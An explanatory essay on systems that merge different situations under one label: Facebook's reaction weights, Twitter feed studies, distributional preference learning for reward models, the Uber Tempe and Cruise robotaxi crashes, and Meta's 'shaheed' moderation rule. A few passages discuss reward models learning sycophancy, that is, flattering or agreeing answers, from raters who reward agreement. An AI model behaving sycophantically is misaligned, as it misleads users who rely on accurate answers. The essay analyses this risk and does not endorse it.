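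In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Employees proposed giving the reactions different weights, which one of them considered an easy fix. The software already stored each reaction separately, so the distinction was lost only in the rule that acted on them. Facebook rejected the proposal that year. One employee later explained that "the voice of caution" had won, because different weights would have meant valuing some emotions more than others.

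Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the *Post* for singling out anger when the higher weight applied to all five reactions. The criticism fairly describes Facebook's original decision. Anger was also the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for "like". The equal weights were still a problem because Facebook counted reactions with different meanings as the same evidence that people wanted a post.

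An angry click can express anger at a post or at the event the post describes, and a weight of zero ignores both kinds. One Facebook employee pointed out that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. After the change, according to Facebook's data scientists, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site stayed the same. Facebook adjusted other signals in the same period, so the new weight may not be the only cause.

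### What people click and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with preferences more directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

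The ranked posts expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. Participants rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political posts 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent was therefore a misleading measure of what users wanted from political posts, though not from posts in general.

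Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each reader from the ten posts they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and political hostility than the engagement-based feed. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. "I want to see posts like this" seems to be another merged label, since it can mean that a post is worth reading or that it takes the reader's side.

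The third feed could draw on only about 20 posts per person, and roughly half of those had already been selected for engagement. With more posts to choose from, people might have picked more civil posts from their opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### When raters want different things

Merging one person's different reasons for approval is one case of a broader problem. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. It can be the criterion the rater used or which rater made the choice.

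With hidden context, preference learning provably ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score.

This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit. Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1.

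| Answer | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 | 40% |

The reward model scores A higher, so training favours A. The majority gains 0.1 from this choice and the minority loses 1.

A chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would give each its favourite answer and achieve an average value of 1. Giving everyone B would achieve 0.94, so merging the groups loses only 0.06, by the formula used for the smoke camera. Preference learning chooses A, which loses 0.40. The other 0.34 is lost because comparisons record which answer a rater prefers but not by how much.

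Borda count also differs from simple majority rule. If the developers add an answer C that everyone values at 0.5, A still wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model now ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The ranking depends partly on which other answers the developers include.

Raters can exploit this. If the majority falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A returns to first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is known to reward such misreporting.

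They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its customers come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot is trained on customers' comparisons of its responses, so it learns to mention the grants less often. This saves most students a little reading, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

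Hidden differences don't always change the ranking. If each rater's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every answer, ranking by Borda count generally agrees with ranking by average value. Tired or careless raters may therefore have little effect on the ranking, but lasting disagreement about particular answers can distort it a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone.

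In theory, numerical ratings avoid this problem, because a model trained to match them with the usual squared-error loss learns the average. But average value is a controversial goal, because it requires putting different people's values on a common scale and gives more influence to people with extreme preferences. That influence helps the poorer students in the college example, but the researchers warn that it could be dangerous in other cases.

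### Predicting a range of scores

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version the reward model gives each answer an average μ and a spread σ. Its loss when raters prefer A to B is

loss = −ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A second version divides the scale into steps and gives each step a probability. Either way, a wide range suggests that raters disagree for reasons the data omit.

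The researchers tested the method on a public collection of conversations in which half of the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and the other half which was more harmless. They combined the halves without giving the reward model labels to distinguish them. They then gave it pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot produce harmful material, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The "cautious" rows in the table compare answers by a value near the bottom of each predicted range.

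| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Stepped scale | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Stepped scale, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

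The best cautious version preferred the harmful answer about half as often as the standard model trained on the same data. Both new versions predicted a range, but they did worse than the standard model until the researchers added caution. The cautious versions agreed with raters on helpfulness about two points less often than the standard model. These figures describe the reward models' choices, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with those models.

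The method did detect that something was missing. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in value came from the answers rather than hidden context. For the version with an average and a spread, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the mixture.

In the worked example, a cautious chooser would pick B, because B's lowest value is 0.9 and A's is 0. Caution helps less with sycophancy. If some raters reward accuracy and others reward agreement, a candid answer and a flattering one can both have a wide range of values, including low ones. Someone would still have to look at the disagreement and decide which reason for approval should count.

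*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a statistical weakness in models that predict an average and a spread, namely that comparisons do not determine these values uniquely. For example, doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The paper proposes adding coarse labels of each answer's quality to determine the values.

### Modelling raters and recording reasons

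Other recent methods keep track of who gave each rating. Raters use scales differently, so one person's 4 out of 5 may mean the same as another's 3. *PEBS* (2026) argues that pooling such ratings produces a model of an average rater who matches no actual person. The method corrects for how each rater uses the scale, which requires a stable identifier for every rater.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds a reward model for each rater. To avoid training thousands of separate networks, it learns a small set of shared reward functions and represents each rater as a weighted mixture of them. For example, if one function favours short answers and another favours a warm tone, one rater might weight them 70% and 30%, and another 30% and 70%. The personalised models are then candidates for a jury. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single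 model can use a few choices from a person who was not in its training data to infer that person's preferences.

Developers cannot remove all the disagreement by dropping a few bad raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently people rated similar items in the PluriHarms dataset. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of unreliable people. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that disagreement can reflect real differences in values or interpretation, and that methods designed to respect diversity can still select one answer for everyone.

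Even with a perfect model of every rater, developers would still have to choose how to use it. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists several possible aims, including the average benefit, the benefit to a subgroup, a personalised result or a compromise that works across groups. In the worked example, a personalised chatbot would give A to the majority and B to the minority. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI likewise promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, saying that one default cannot suit everyone.

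Personalisation accounts for differences between users, but it doesn't separate one user's different reasons for approving. A model that learns that a particular user approves of agreement may predict that user's clicks very well and so become more sycophantic. To prevent this, developers need to know why the user approved. The conversations used to test distributional preference learning included a simple form of this information, because the collectors had asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* cites more detailed work that trains reward models with scores for individual attributes of an answer.

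A feedback form could ask separately whether a reply was correct, useful or kind, which would distinguish a friendly answer from an accurate one when the user can tell the difference. But a user with a mistaken belief will sincerely mark an answer that agrees with it as correct, and developers would need to check the facts independently to discover the mistake.

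## Self-driving cars: object categories that decide how a person is expected to move

A self-driving car's software predicts where an object will go based partly on the category it gives the object. This is often useful, since a vehicle in a traffic lane will probably continue along it. But if the software puts a person in the wrong category, or in one for which it predicts no movement, the car may plan to drive through a place where that person is about to walk.

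On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself while an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains what the software did, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives its conclusions about the causes.

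### From a detected object to a predicted path

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software tracked each object and put it in one of four categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", for unknown objects. It gave objects in most categories a goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to travel along that lane in the direction of traffic. The software used the goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict several possible paths. If one of these paths crossed the car's path, the car changed its plan.

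Three design choices mattered in Tempe:

- An "other" object had no goal. The software treated it as stationary, and did not consider it a possible obstacle unless it was already directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict a path from the person's measured speed, but only while it kept categorising them as a pedestrian.
- When the software changed an object's category, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

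Each choice is understandable by itself. Nobody can say in advance where an unknown object is going, and a record of how a "vehicle" moved may be misleading if the object was never a vehicle. Together, the choices allowed the software to track a person for several seconds without predicting that she would cross the road.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The woman was walking from the car's left to its right. The car was in the right-hand lane, so she had to cross the left lane before reaching its path.

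| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other (from lidar, as are all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between stationary and along the left lane |
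| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it held back emergency braking for the next second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

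The software detected her almost six seconds before the crash but never categorised her as a pedestrian. For more than four of those seconds, none of its predictions put her in the car's path.

### Why she seemed to be standing still

Software that calculates speed from positions needs at least two of them. Suppose a person is 20 feet from the car's path and, a second later, 15.5 feet from it. The person is approaching at 4.5 feet per second and, at that speed, will reach the path in about 3.4 more seconds. If the software discards the first position, the second alone doesn't show whether the person is moving or standing still.

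This happened repeatedly in Tempe. Radar estimated the woman's speed 5.6 seconds before impact, but when lidar first detected her at 5.2 seconds, the software treated her as a new object with no history. Each later change of category erased her history again. A new category could immediately assign her a goal, as "bicycle" did at 1.2 seconds, but after the earlier changes the software first predicted that she was stationary.

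The missing history explains only some of the bad predictions. From 5.2 to 4.2 seconds, the software kept her in the category "other" and treated her as stationary, as it did all objects in that category. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds, it kept her in the category "bicycle". For most of that time it had some history of her movement, yet it continued to predict that she would travel along the left lane while she was walking across it. It apparently gave more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to her measured movement.

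At 1.5 seconds, the car classified the woman as an unknown object partly in its lane, wrongly predicted that she would stay still, and planned to steer around her to the right. That plan would have been reasonable for a cardboard box, but she was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the plan was no longer possible.

### A wrong category or a merged one?

The software's error was mainly an ordinary misclassification, since the "pedestrian" category was available and it assigned her to others. If it had classified her as a pedestrian from the start, it would have kept her tracking history and might have predicted the crossing from her speed, even without assigning her a goal. The rules attached to the categories made the error much more dangerous.

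Grouping different situations under one label also contributed. "Other" covered both objects that would stay still and people the software had not yet recognised, so it was unsafe to treat everything in that category as stationary. "Bicycle" had a similar problem, because someone riding a bicycle usually follows the lane, while someone pushing one may cross it.

Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its operator training covered jaywalking, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers during tests. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. But the software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk.

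### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. When it detected one, it waited one second before acting. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the wait began.

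If the danger remained after the wait, the car braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the crash. If it would not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the one-second wait because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Needless braking can be dangerous. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these, if any, followed unnecessary braking. But the wait applied to real emergencies as well as false alarms, and in Tempe the car travelled about 60 feet during it.

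Removing the wait alone would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7, and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that began braking under those limits 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. To avoid the crash, the software would have had to either predict her path sooner or brake more sharply than Uber allowed.

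### The operator and the disabled Volvo brakes

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her mobile phone, which was streaming a video, distracted her throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

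Investigators also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and failing to address "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. In the autumn before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Further factors, according to the NTSB, were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected.

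The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with this system active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. These are Volvo's own results and assume the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested the same model on a closed course with a moving dummy. The car either avoided it or slowed down significantly.

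In Volvo's simulation, the emergency brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software detected an emergency. So even then, despite the poor path predictions, a system that could brake harder and did not wait might have prevented the crash, because a slower car would have given the woman time to walk clear.

The NTSB expects a driving system under development to make errors, so it criticizes the missing safeguards as much as the errors. The categories explain why the software predicted the wrong path, but not why nobody was watching the road or why the backup brakes were off.

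### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions even if the category changed. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, Uber removed the one-second wait, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash and let braking build up four times as fast. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, and each test car carried two people.

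Uber then ran the sensor data from Tempe through a version of the software from September 2018. The company reported that the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian about 290 feet away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. The software began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied closely. The simulation also doesn't show how much difference keeping an object's history makes, because the new software included other changes. And since the new software categorised the woman correctly, the simulation didn't test what happens when the category keeps changing. A more informative test would have forced the new software to alternate between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", as the old one did, and checked whether it still predicted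 the crossing.

Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe, so the result may not hold on faster roads.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a different error led a driverless car to drag a woman along a road in San Francisco. The car, a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, was crossing a junction beside a Nissan with a human driver. The woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped briefly, then moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

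Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and published the analysis in a regulatory filing (Cruise, 2024). The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford points out that the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). The analysis still explains fairly clearly why the car moved again.

After a collision, the software chose its response based partly on what the car had hit and where. To find the point of impact, it used the object's tracked position immediately before the collision. By then the woman was lying close to the front of the car, and the lidar sensors used for this purpose could detect only her raised leg, which extended towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side collision.

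A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but the software treated a side collision as less severe, so the car tried to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the software didn't detect this because of an error in its digital map. The car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and reached 7.7 mph. The woman's body was resisting the car's movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others, and the car stopped for good only after its software detected the difference.

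Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the same explanation. The recall covered 950 copies of the driverless software and updated the part that detects collisions and chooses what to do next. Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still in the same situation, but the report doesn't explain how the new version decides. The company estimated that the old version could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

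This was mainly a misclassification. The software had separate categories for frontal and side collisions, with different responses, and it assigned this collision to the wrong category. With the correct category, the car would have stayed where it was.

The grouping could still be a problem in another crash. A person hit from the side may be standing clear of the car or may have fallen under it, and pulling over is much more dangerous if the person is under the car. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), an automated vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car should have needed permission from a remote human assistant before moving. The car had recent evidence that it had probably hit a pedestrian, and it had then lost track of her. The assistants connected only after it had started to pull over.

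### A pedestrian about to enter the lane

The two investigations disagree more about the seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman. Its software had tracked her correctly for more than half a minute and had predicted that she would cross the robotaxi's lane, which she did. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, her predicted path and the Nissan's were already consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

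The robotaxi's planning software treated a pedestrian in the next lane as having left its path. This grouped people who would keep walking with people whom another car was about to hit, although only the second group might suddenly return to the robotaxi's lane. The case for calling this failure a merge is stronger than for the side collision, because the software had the information to tell the two situations apart but its planning did not use it.

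After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi categorised her correctly only some of the time, and it stopped doing so altogether 0.3 seconds before it hit her. It began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact because it detected something in the road ahead, but it had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping would have taken another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Exponent adds that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

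That last claim is hard to reconcile with the firm's own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. The woman had only just landed in the lane by then, so the car would have had to react instantly to her landing, but it would have had about two seconds more if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman emphasises this point and notes that earlier braking could at least have made the impact less severe. He also objects that the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, which he considers inconsistent with California's rules on approaching a crosswalk.

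Other evidence raised questions about how Cruise's cars predicted movement. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, investigated whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for an earlier recall describes software that could, in rare circumstances, wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, which bend in the middle. The two parts can head in different directions, so a single predicted movement may not fit both.

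### What to assume about an unknown object

Cruise's software had a safer default for unknown objects than Uber's did. When choosing how to respond to a collision, it treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects, including anything unclassified, as a vulnerable road user (a person outside a vehicle). Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent loss of the "pedestrian" category did not contribute to the decision to pull over. Koopman likewise credits the car with making an emergency stop for an unidentified obstacle because the obstacle might have been a person.

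This rule also merges different situations, since it gives a cardboard box the same protection as a child, but the likely mistake is usually much less harmful.

As with the fire camera, how likely danger must be before the car should act depends on how bad each mistake would be. If hitting a person is 100,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance that the object is a person is above 1 in 100,000. This assumes that stopping would prevent the collision and that hitting anything else does no harm. The threshold also depends on traffic, because a sudden stop on a fast road can cause a serious crash behind the car.

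The Uber and Cruise documents describe software from 2018 and 2023, so they do not establish how driverless cars in 2025 and 2026 handle objects they cannot classify. Both crashes show the value of tracking an object's movement separately from its category. A car that tracks an unknown object moving towards its lane can slow down before identifying it. Such tracking still depends on what the sensors can detect. In San Francisco, the software treated the woman as a vulnerable road user, but the car still moved because the software had the wrong position for her.

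## Content moderation: one ruling for every use of a word

When Cruise's software could not classify an object, it treated the object as a possible person, because failing to recognize a person could kill someone. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, took a similar precaution with the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". Some people use the word to praise dead terrorists. Until 2024, Meta removed any post it found that used the word about someone on its list of dangerous people, even if the post was a news report or a complaint about the state of a road.

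The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) describes the rule in detail. The Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions and operates independently, although its money comes from a trust that Meta funds. According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), its decisions on individual posts are binding, but Meta only has to respond publicly to its policy recommendations within 60 days.

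### What the rule removed

Meta's list covers terrorist groups, hate groups, criminal organisations and individuals linked to them. The company does not publish the list, but bases it partly on public United States government lists, including one of drug traffickers. Meta's rules banned "praise" of anyone in the top tier of its list, but normally allowed users to report on them, discuss them neutrally or condemn them.

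Meta counted any use of "shaheed" about a listed person as praise, and none of the exceptions applied. When a post was removed, the user also got a "severe strike", and after a few of these they could lose their account. In December 2023 Meta replaced its ban on praise with bans on "glorification" and "unclear references", but it kept removing the same posts.

Meta reasoned that "shaheed" means "martyr", and that in English a martyr is someone who suffered or died for a justified cause, but it acknowledged that the word has no direct English equivalent. Speakers of Arabic, and of the many languages that have borrowed the word, use it for people who die in accidents, wars and natural disasters. It is also a first name and a surname. New Zealand's government used the plural, "shuhada", for the victims of the Christchurch shooting.

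The Oversight Board gives examples of what the rule removed. A government might use the honorific "shaheed" in a press release confirming a listed person's death. A human rights campaigner might use it while describing how a state executed someone without trial. A resident might complain about a road named after a listed person, with "shaheed" in its name. Under Meta's rule, all three posts counted as praise, as did a post celebrating an attack.

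Meta had therefore knowingly merged different situations under the label "praise". Better classifiers would not have helped the resident with the bad road, because the rule itself required removing the complaint. The Board thought the rule also led to mistakes in enforcement, by discouraging moderators from looking at context. For example, a post that mourns a relative as "shaheed" and condemns the listed people who killed him breaks no rule, but a moderator who ignores context might remove it because it contains both the word and the names.

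Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It also admitted that it might be removing a significant amount of speech not intended as praise, particularly by Arabic speakers. The opinion gives no figures for either.

After the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza, researchers for the Board reviewed more than 12,000 public posts containing the word "shaheed" and found two that supported Hamas. This suggests that most uses of the word are harmless, but it offers only limited, indirect evidence about the uses the rule covered. The researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, and nearly all of these described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed person or group.

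### Why some people wanted to keep it

Terrorist organisations do use "shaheed" to glorify people who die while committing violence. A minority of the Board's members thought this could encourage recruitment, and that the danger justified the rule even though it restricted free expression. CyberWell's *Shaheed*, an advocacy group's response to the opinion, accepts that the word has several meanings but argues that people were still using it on Meta's platforms to glorify attacks. The group had urged the Board to keep the rule and had urged Meta to spend more on enforcing it.

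There is also a practical argument for ignoring intent. Two users can post the same photograph of a dead militant with the same one-word honorific as the caption, one in admiration and the other because local custom requires it for the dead. A reviewer with a long queue has little chance of telling the two motives apart. A rule that ignores intent is at least quick to apply, and different reviewers will usually apply it the same way.

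As with the fire camera, the best single policy depends on the mix of cases and on how bad each mistake is. If leaving up a post that glorifies an attacker is 50 times as bad as removing an innocent one, removing all the posts is better than leaving them all up when more than about 2% glorify an attacker. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The Board lacked data on both harm and wrongful removals. It found no research showing that the word causes violence, although it noted individual cases that linked a desire for martyrdom to violent acts. Some of the minority saw the lack of data as a reason to be cautious and keep the rule. The majority gave more weight to the known damage to journalism and public debate, and to the burden on Arabic speakers and Muslims. It also pointed out that Meta's other rules would still ban glorifying or supporting listed people and inciting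 violence.

The majority's case does not depend on treating all the posts alike, since a post often contains more evidence than the one word.

### From the rule to the training data

Meta used classifiers as well as human reviewers. It told the Board that an Arabic classifier does an initial review of posts under the dangerous-individuals policy. For its classifiers in general, Meta sets thresholds for leaving a post up, sending it to a reviewer or removing it.

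Meta explains in its reply to the Board, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), that reviewers' decisions help train its classifiers. For each violation, the reviewer records which policy the post broke. Meta doesn't describe what this meant for "shaheed", but a reviewer who obeyed the rule would have removed the complaint about the road and marked it as a violation of the dangerous-individuals policy. The post would then probably have become a training example with the same label as a celebration of an attack.

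A classifier trained on many such examples is likely to give a high score to any post that combines "shaheed" with the name of a militant, including news reports. It could also give high scores to posts about people who are not on the list, since it may process a name in a funeral notice much like the names in its training data.

Reviewers' decisions also feed Meta's lists of known violating content, which its software uses to find matching posts. One reviewer's decision can therefore affect copies that no reviewer has seen.

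This makes the rule harder to undo. Meta could give reviewers new instructions in a day, but the classifiers would still learn the old rule from the old examples until the company relabelled those examples, dropped them or added a larger number of new ones. Meta does reassess many classifiers after each human review, and it sends reviewers posts on which the classifiers do badly, so new decisions should gradually correct the scores.

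The Board also criticised how Meta measured accuracy, which Meta was then testing across the dangerous-individuals policy as a whole. In effect, the Board was warning of hidden stratification, where an overall accuracy figure could hide poor accuracy on posts containing "shaheed". It asked Meta to publish each classifier's sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) so that people could compare them across languages or regions.

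By May 2024 Meta had begun measuring accuracy for separate types of violation within the policy, but it declined to publish the results. While the ban was in force, even a perfect audit of this kind would have counted removing the road complaint as correct.

Some people who advised the Board wanted Meta to stop using automation to moderate the word. Others suggested using automation only to send posts to human reviewers. The Board replied that Meta needs automation to handle the number of posts it receives, and that many of the proposals would not work at that scale.

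### Three options and six signals

When Meta asked the Board for advice in February 2023, it offered three options. The first was to keep the rule. The second allowed a post to stay up if a reviewer confirmed that it fitted one of the usual exceptions, and if it contained no other praise and no "signal of violence". The third no longer required a post to fit an exception, and checked only for other violations and signals of violence.

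Meta proposed six signals:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so
- military language
- a reference to arson, looting or other destruction of property
- a reference to a known violent incident
- a threat of violence against people, or support for it

The Board started from the third option but kept only the first two signals unchanged. It narrowed "a known violent incident" to events that Meta officially designated, such as terrorist attacks. It rejected military language and property damage as too broad, and threats of violence as unnecessary because another policy already bans them. It also restored the exceptions, so a news report could stay up even if it showed a weapon. In Pakistan, for example, news media may show a dead militant with his gun without admiring him.

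The table applies each proposal to five imagined posts that call a listed person "shaheed".

| Post | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Board's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report that the person died of an illness | Removed | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Complaint about a road named after the person | Removed | Stays only if an exception fits | Stays | Stays |
| News report that the person died in a well-known gun battle, which Meta has not designated | Removed | Removed | Removed | Stays |
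| News report with a photograph of the person holding a rifle | Removed | Removed | Removed | Stays if the intent to report is clear |
| The same photograph with only the person's name and "shaheed" | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The second row shows why Meta thought the second option would be harder to run. A reviewer would have to decide which exception, if any, covers a complaint about a road. Under the third option, the reviewer only has to check that the post contains no weapon, threat or other violation. A classifier can probably also learn to detect a rifle more reliably than it can learn to detect a neutral attitude.

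The fourth row again requires reviewers to make the hard judgement. Meta worried that they would struggle to decide whether a post with a photograph of an armed man was really neutral. The Board accepted that the exceptions made its proposal more complicated, but considered them essential for journalism.

### What changed after the opinion

In May 2024 Meta said it wanted to test whether three signals were enough. It drafted new guidance, gathered real posts from countries where the word is common, and had its policy and enforcement teams label them. On 2 July Meta reported that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, and promised to adopt them in full. Meta called these results initial and gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmful posts the three discarded signals would have caught.

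According to the Oversight Board, Meta agreed to carry out five of the Board's seven recommendations fully and the other two partly. But SMEX, a digital rights organisation, found the response vague and objected that Meta still kept its lists of dangerous people and banned terms secret.

In October 2024 Meta told the Board that it had finished revising its internal guidance and expected to update its public rules in 2025. Changing the rule had taken more than four years, counting from an internal review that began in 2020 and ended without agreement.

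The main public evidence of the effect is a count by the Oversight Board's data team, which compared March to August 2024, before the change, with October 2024 to April 2025. Across the 31,498 posts analyzed, the daily number of posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) cites this figure as the impact of the change.

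The increase is consistent with Meta having stopped removing harmless posts, but it could have other causes. The count includes every popular post with the word, even those not about a listed person, so a change in the news could raise the total. Meta also reduced moderation generally during the second period. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that removals fell by as much as 50% after policy changes in January 2025. Comparing "shaheed" with similar words that the rule never covered would help separate these causes.

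The count also doesn't show which posts stayed up, and some of the extra ones may glorify attackers. Judging the new rule would require a random sample of posts about listed people from before and after the change, including those Meta removed, labeled by people who know the language and the local context.

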